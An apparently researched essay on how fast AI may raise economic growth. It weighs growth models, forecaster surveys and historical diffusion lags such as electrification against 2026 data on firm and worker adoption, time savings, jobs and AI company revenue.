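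The paper is preliminary, with a note on its first page that the numbers may change, and they already have. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the February version, in which the extra income in 2060 was 19% and the machines' advantage was at least 5 points a year, compared with 13% and 3 points in the version of 29 March. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the paper's two authors gave that month, puts infinite income about two centuries away even with full automation, and mentions no simulation based on the computer industry. The estimate moved from two centuries to about 35 years because of a different assumption about which part of history AI will resemble.

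### How long the last tasks hold out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. In it, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the money would be. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development. Coey would add a stock of digital workers that investment can enlarge, much like the AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's models. He also doubts that a relationship between research and ideas estimated from the past will still hold with AI, which may help scientists find and combine earlier work. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. He was writing about the earlier version of the model, but the March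 version has the same structure.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This is true in the model, because if machines can do every task, slow human improvement doesn't limit growth. Jones and Tonetti allow for full automation, but their slow simulation effectively rules it out for the next several decades. The blogger also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

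His case for 2030 is weaker. He relies mainly on METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, most of them in software, and asserts that the trend also holds for physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor replies that robots will soon do any of these tasks that growth depends on, and that growth may not depend on dementia care. But people pay for care, so it counts as output. If care stayed slow while everything else became cheap, it would take up a growing share of spending and hold down measured growth, even as factories multiplied.

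*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model with a much faster result. The model links several research sectors, so that progress in one helps the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. The other side disputes that condition, so the two models differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and less in how the economy works.

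Economists such as Jones reply that automation has gone on for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. Jones also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

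He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says a change can be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the same interpretation of his work, that AI may advance rapidly and cause major changes while total growth looks fairly ordinary for years.

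The historical record is good evidence that a brilliant invention need not raise growth, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can learn most jobs, because no earlier machine could. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes with reality somewhere between them, but automation could happen faster than in the fast one. If machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks each year, half of those tasks still need people after 17 years. Anyone who expects general-purpose robots by 2030 is predicting much faster automation than that.

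### Estimates for a single decade

A separate debate concerns the next ten years, with AI not much better than today's. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the following decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the likely savings, and thought that most of the exposed tasks were low-value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated about 0.7 points a year, with a range of 0.5 to 1.3 according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

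Acemoglu estimates that AI would add less than 1% to output over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel estimate about 7%. That difference would matter a great deal for public finances, but both figures are far below explosive growth. Both estimates date from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Aghion and Bunel based theirs on a study of which tasks GPT-4 could do with additional software. The estimates cover what AI of that generation might add once firms used it, and were not meant to predict what more capable systems could do. Aghion and Bunel also say the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

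### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals and policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. Respondents considered three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could match people on price and reliability, but respondents could assume that firms would be slow to adopt it and that laws would delay its use.

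On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, a moderate one 47% and a slow one 39%. The median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 were as follows.

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
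| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth to be about one percentage point higher two decades later. US growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) lists reasons for modest forecasts, including shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity. Some economists also thought that rapid progress could lead to war, social collapse or many people leaving work, so a low growth forecast does not always imply a smooth transition.

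Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about AI's long-run economic effects remained when the experts assumed AI with the same capabilities. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", who had argued that people disagree about the economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Better evidence about capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unsettled.

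The survey is limited evidence against explosive growth. Most of the experts invited did not take part, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. When the researchers pooled the forecasts to show the spread of opinion, they capped growth at 10%, although some AI experts had predicted far more. The medians indicate typical opinion, but the pooled figures cannot show how many people expect 30% growth.

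The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself might arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

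Those dates assume that AGI arrives at all, so they make it seem closer than the full forecast implies. Multiplying by the probability that it arrives gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition also leaves out physical work, so an economy could have AGI in this sense and still depend on people to wire buildings and care for the sick.

Yet the same experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did. They evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. They may also be underestimating how fast it improves. In the survey, they predicted the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. The median prediction was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours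 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

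## What limits how fast a working technology spreads?

A machine that can do a job changes little until somebody buys it, connects it to existing systems and rearranges the work around it. Growth models mostly skip this period or treat it as a short delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its economic effects to take decades, even if AI research speeds up without limit.

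### From a method to daily use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the product, and diffusion is the wider process of use spreading and firms, habits and laws changing to suit it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example that covers all four. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor on it, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people come to expect software tailored to them.

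Each step between a new method and its use across the economy can only happen so fast, so a leap in methods does not immediately transform the economy. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and much of a lawyer's work is making judgements that have no single correct answer. The steps also depend on one another, because companies learn what to build by watching how people use their existing products.

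### Testing where mistakes are costly

AI spreads most slowly where an error can ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables, and none used the methods behind today's language models.

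Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, and their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, found the tool accurate in its own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That variable was an excellent predictor in old records, but it was no help at the bedside, where the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before doctors did. The example counts somewhat against their argument, since hospitals were already using the tool when its failure came to light.

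Self-driving cars show how caution slows development. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took a few hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because companies had to limit how many unproven cars they put on the road.

Showing that a technology rarely causes accidents takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take sixty years. Ten thousand cars would take about seven months, but a regulator would first have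 to allow ten thousand unproven cars on the road.

### What organisations know, and what nobody knows yet

In less dangerous work, a more mundane obstacle is that much of what an organisation knows exists only in the heads of its staff, such as which customer always pays late or which step in the manual everyone skips. Developers can't train AI on knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers will have to refine their products sector by sector, and for complex tasks perhaps firm by firm. Privacy laws and trade secrets also limit how far one firm's experience can help another.

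New knowledge about people takes even longer to gain, because nobody can be sure what a drug or a tax will do without trying it on patients or taxpayers, and societies limit the number of such experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor think this puts a hard limit on how fast AI could advance medicine or economic policy, and that societies should keep that limit.

### Why electric factories took forty years to pay off

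The best-known case of slow diffusion is the electric motor. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found a precedent in early electrification for the slow growth of American productivity during a wave of innovation in microelectronics. The first central power stations opened in 1881, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the paper. Another summary, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory power reached 50% around 1920. Productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929, and David found that the acceleration correlated with the installation of electric motors.

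The delay had a lot to do with the design of steam-powered factories. One large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and all the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts, belts and layout, as *The Productivity Paradox* describes, so they gained little.

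The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in a lighter, single-storey building, and a broken shaft no longer stopped the whole factory. But this required new buildings, and owners with sound old ones had little reason to pull them down. Managers also had to learn to organise production differently. Narayanan and Kapoor note that firms had to change how they hired and trained people too, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy.

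Critics said that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. But the forty years that electrification took are a poor forecast for AI. Much of that time went into building power grids and waiting for old factories to wear out, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already have. Electric power and small motors also improved greatly over the period, so some owners were waiting for a technology that suited them. The more useful lesson is that firms gained little until they reorganised, which they had to learn to do by trying.

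Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, explains that a new technology can seem to hurt productivity at first because firms and workers spend time and money learning to use it. Erik Brynjolfsson, an organiser of "We Must Act Now", and his co-authors Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and the later rise the productivity J-curve.

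Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their firm moves ten of them to planning a new way of working. Output falls to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. If the new methods later allow all 100 workers to make 130 units, productivity rises by 44% from its low point. That exaggerates the improvement, which is only 30% from the start. Even the 30% is partly a return on planning that the firm never recorded as an investment.

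Because of the J-curve, productivity is a poor early warning. Flat figures could mean that AI is having little effect, or that firms are preparing for a large one. They don't prove that there is plenty of time to adapt, because productivity may be about to rise.

### Have the lags become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied how long 15 technologies took to reach different countries, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the curve of its use there, which tends to rise steeply at first and then more steadily. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the version of the paper published in 2010. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention, and this trend ran through the whole two centuries, starting long before digital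 technology.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. These are some of the average lags they found.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
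| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have clearly become shorter overall, but the evidence for very short ones is thin. The only technologies in the sample invented since 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the researchers counted everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they used it. Solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still spread slowly if it is expensive. The measured lags also depend on the starting date chosen. The researchers date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars before 1900.

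Fink and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the lag. In rich countries, it falls by about 0.7% with each later year of invention, which halves it about once a century. Extended to a technology invented in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, that line gives a lag of about ten years. The line for developing countries falls faster and gives about eight. New technologies usually reach poor countries later, so the lines are probably unreliable that far out.

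These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive, a delay that AI has largely avoided. People in most countries could open ChatGPT soon after its release. But countries also differ in how much they use a technology after it arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2022) found that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of the income gap that opened between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use explain its widening in the twentieth. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones.

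Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' depth of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But a technology can reach a country quickly and still take decades to change how its people work.

### The case that AI will spread faster

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest users will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in a treatment plan. Because a language model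 is general and takes instructions in plain language, people can use it much as they would an assistant, sometimes against their employer's rules.

The AI Futures Project also expects the most important early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know the technology better than anyone, face little regulation and can use a new model immediately. The group accepts that factories will take longer, especially where they need robots, but expects AI to help with engineering and paperwork.

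Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to AI doesn't show how much people use it or what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They think instant access speeds up diffusion only slightly, because it removes only one of many obstacles.

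The two sides also cite different figures for how many doctors use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The gap is so large that the two surveys almost certainly measured different things.

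The example of the thinking models also suggests that what looks like human slowness can be partly a fault in the product. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added a switch that chose the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. A company can fix faults like this for hundreds of millions of people in a day.

AI might also do much of the work of integrating itself into a firm. Unlike an electric motor, which could not rearrange a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to the firm's records, read the manuals and ask employees about what the manuals leave out. A sufficiently capable agent could even use the same email and accounts as the person it replaced, so the firm would hardly have to change at first. Factory owners did something similar when they put an electric motor where the steam engine had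 been. The firm would save on wages, but the larger gains would still depend on a redesign.

So far, companies that sell AI rely heavily on people for this work. According to the newsletter, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their needs. *Recursive self-improvement*, a set of reading notes, reports that OpenAI has since announced a separate company to place such engineers inside client organisations. OpenAI would have little reason to pay these engineers if its models could do all of this work alone.

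Competition could spread a technology without waiting for existing companies to reorganise, but only where fast adopters can take business from slow ones. A company founded around AI has no old departments to merge and no staff to retrain, just as a new factory in 1920 had no shafts to remove. If it can offer the same service for half the price, its older rivals have to change quickly or lose their customers. This is plausible in software, marketing or translation, where a newcomer needs few permits and little equipment. It is much less plausible in banking or medicine, where a newcomer also needs licences and years to build trust. Courts and tax offices have no competitors.

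### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, people from both sides agreed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top human experts. They also agreed that if somebody builds and deploys such AI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

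How strong AGI could be built remains in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't come out of a laboratory alone, because AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research first and then advance very quickly. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Much of the disagreement about diffusion is therefore about whether AI needs to spread through the economy before it can become that capable. In a footnote to their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

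Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) kept to the thesis in May, writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that new products, changes in how firms work and regulation still stand between a new capability and its economic effect. They added that an attacker who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The same month, they and several colleagues criticised Google for leaving out the details needed to check its claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

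Narayanan and Kapoor have also written about particular occupations. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from February on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper and one from June called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". Law is an example of their 2025 point that competition can absorb the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as fast, they may send each other twice as many documents.

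### What very capable AI could and could not speed up

Turning a method into a product mostly means writing and testing software, so this limit should weaken most as AI improves. Unwritten knowledge should also become less of an obstacle. A new employee learns how an office really works within months, by asking colleagues and making mistakes, and AI that learned as efficiently could do the same. If the firms involved allowed it, one copy could then pass what it had learned to thousands of others.

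The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars have taken decades because today's AI needs so much data, and that future AI may need far less, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. This is a good argument about learning to drive, but it does not settle how to prove that a driver is safe. People let teenagers drive because society has a century of experience with human drivers. A new AI driver would have no such record, however quickly it learned, so it would still need to drive the 300 million miles to prove its safety, unless simulations became good enough for regulators to trust or the public accepted less proof.

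AI has little control over how long the effects of an experiment take to appear, whether in schools or in drug trials. If a school reform is meant to raise pupils' earnings as adults, researchers must wait for the pupils to grow up. Similarly, AI could draw up a plan to reorganise a large workforce in an afternoon, but the staff would still need time to understand the new arrangements, argue about them, get used to them and trust them.

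Laws, licences and professional codes also change only as fast as people can change them, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous cost. But a government that feared falling behind a rival might suspend its rules and exempt AI from safety tests long before anyone had shown that it was safe. Legal limits therefore slow AI only as long as the people in charge want them to. They slow it most in hospitals and courts, where people already insist on evidence, and least in AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready.

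## How fast is AI spreading through the economy now?

In the United States, about a quarter of businesses used AI by autumn 2026. About four in ten workers used generative AI (systems like ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) in their jobs, but they used it in only about one working hour in twenty. People who expect a transformation within years tend to cite the rapid growth in users, while those who expect it to take decades cite the small share of work that involves AI.

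### Firms that use AI

The main official record of AI's spread is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once in twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services. Depending on firm size, 3% to 5% of firms said yes in late 2023, and 7% to 13% did in September 2025.

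The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so a firm that uses a chatbot only in its accounts department now counts. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was about 12% under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30% under the new wording by February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the change in wording, so joining the two series into one curve would be misleading.

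Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every reading for the broader question and shows steady growth, from 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. An executive order then required the Bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The change seems to have made little difference, since the next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%.

That is a rise of about eight percentage points a year. If adoption follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, the same pace would bring it to half of all firms around the start of 2029 and to 90% around 2033. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee used AI once in two weeks. Health care and social assistance businesses reported above-average use (27.6%), although mistakes there can do serious harm. A clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that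 uses it to diagnose patients.

Firms also report whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their predictions have become more accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, a technology news site, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Actual use had not far exceeded expectations by then, as it should if adoption suddenly sped up.

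Other surveys give much higher figures. TechInformed also reported on a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note that compares three of them. Around the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 310. If only the large firm adopts AI and half its staff use it, 10% of firms have adopted AI, about 39% of workers use it and about 78% work for a firm that has adopted it.

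Firm size explains part of the real gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Federal Reserve economists add that people interpret the questions differently, that executives and workers know different things, and that some respondents may give the answer that sounds best.

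*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census share. The data appear to come from Ramp, which provides company payment cards, and its customers are unlikely to be typical of American firms.

### Hours of work

Since 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have measured how much people use generative AI. They survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter and weight the answers to match official population figures. In August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of these adults used generative AI for some purpose and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took.

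The share of working hours spent using generative AI is much smaller than the share of workers who use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a rise in the share of hours from about 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. By August it had fallen to 5.3%. The share of workers using generative AI also fell. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) put it at 45.2% in May, and it then dropped to about its level of the previous November.

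The drop is hard to interpret. With roughly 3,500 workers in each wave, random sampling alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly five points. But Gallup, which surveyed 21,648 employees in August, found no decline. It found that 16% used AI every day and 32% at least a few times a week, according to Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026). The February figures were 13% and 28%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Summer holidays may have affected the August wave, or slightly different people may have answered. There was a similar false alarm in 2025, when the investment firm Apollo charted an apparent decline in AI use at large companies. Those companies then reported rising use through 2026.

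If the hours involving AI kept growing at their average rate from 2024 to May 2026, AI would be involved in half of all working hours after about eight years. Using the average rate through August 2026, one survey wave later, lengthens the forecast to more than fifteen years. Electric motors took about twenty years to make a similar climb in American factories.

Records from workplace computers suggest even lighter use for many people. Exame reports that ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analysed 443 million working hours at 1,111 organisations and found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools. The data cover only ActivTrak's customers, though, and time spent in a tool may not match time spent on work the tool helps with.

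In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had more than 70% of workers using it. At least half of workers used it for fewer than 3% of tasks. The economists call this "widespread but shallow".

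Workers who use AI for only a few tasks could quickly start using it for more. Bick and colleagues found that workers who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, and that experienced users apply it to more tasks. This fits the idea that learning to use AI takes effort at first, but finding new uses afterward takes little. Workers in nearly identical jobs also differ greatly in how much they use AI, so many could use it more by copying a colleague, without waiting for a better model. However, clerical workers use AI less than researchers predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of limited technical skills or because of privacy rules, which would still apply to workers who tried to copy a colleague.

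### Time saved and work produced

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. They put the saving at 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It was 2.1% in August. If workers' estimates are right, an hour of work with AI did what would otherwise have taken about an hour and 24 minutes.

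The saving has grown by about 0.4 percentage points a year. If workers turned all of it into extra output, annual growth would be about 0.4 points higher, which is between Acemoglu's estimate for the decade after 2024 and Aghion and Bunel's. Raising American growth from 2% to 10% would take gains twenty times as large. The calculation leaves out higher-quality work and new products, which AI might also bring.

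Time savings have grown much faster in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (2026) describes a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 workers, in which the share using generative AI rose from 51.8% to 66.5% in a year. Users saved 9.2% of their working time, up from 3.8%. If users and non-users work similar hours, the saving across all workers tripled from about 2% to 6%.

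But the Korean workers who saved more time hardly produced more or better work than those who saved less. The correlation between time saved and the increase in work volume was only 0.08, so differences in time saved accounted for less than 1% of the variation in extra work. The correlation with quality was 0.09. Noise in self-reports lowers correlations, and some people may have used the time to rest. The Bank of Korea recommended that companies reorganise work to help employees use the time better.

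There is a similar gap in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI agents are most capable in software, so this is strong evidence for weak links. Interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 of its American customers suggest what some of those links are. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, when engineers wrote more code, the need to review it, make strategic decisions and close sales slowed the gains.

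Reports of earnings from AI have not risen with its use either. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across organisations of all sizes, 37% of respondents attributed any earnings to AI, about the same as in 2025.

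The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, which suggests that the yes-or-no question wasn't hiding growing profits at companies that already had some. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents reported that AI had made them personally more productive. More than 40% of the people asked about their own AI use were top executives, so this figure may reflect executives' views more than those of typical employees. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI.

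The flat earnings figures could reflect the early dip of the productivity J-curve, or a technology whose benefits are mostly small. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years and see whether those that reorganised early outperform the rest. In Anthropic's interviews, the most valuable uses almost always involved changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, which hints at the J-curve explanation. But Anthropic sells to large employers and so has an interest in this finding, and the economists chose the sample for variety, not to represent all firms.

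### Jobs

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

Remote work may explain part of the gap. People use AI most in jobs they can do from home. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees in such jobs used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 32% of all employees. If employers find it hard to train beginners over video calls, they might hire fewer of them whether or not they use AI. Studies may also misjudge which jobs are exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues warn that exposure estimates based on chatbot conversations are probably inaccurate, because the software that sorts the conversations usually doesn't know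 the user's occupation. They include work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among the studies that use such estimates.

Employers' reports are consistent with a slowdown in hiring, which would hurt people looking for a first job before those who already had one. About two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews hired fewer people than they would have without AI, but only two had eliminated a role entirely and put someone out of work. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its small-business programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported that 84% of the owners who used AI had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

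AI has reduced workforces less often than survey respondents expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction. Even if that figure is again about double the outcome, about a fifth of organisations would cut jobs because of AI within a year.

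### Sales of AI

Of the measures of AI's spread, AI companies' revenue looks most like a fast transformation. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

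None of these figures is audited. They are run rates, which companies typically calculate by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so a fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its sales over the past year. Together the two companies' run rates come to about $135 billion, or roughly a thousandth of world output. Few industries of that size have kept tripling their sales every year for long, but if these two companies did so for four years, their combined run rate would reach about $11 trillion, close to a tenth of today's world output.

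Revenue is strong evidence that customers want AI, but it doesn't show that they have profited from it. A company can buy AI for every employee in a week and take years to learn how to use it. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents reported that operating costs had already limited their use of AI, so some customers may cut back if the benefits don't arrive.

### What would count for years and what for decades

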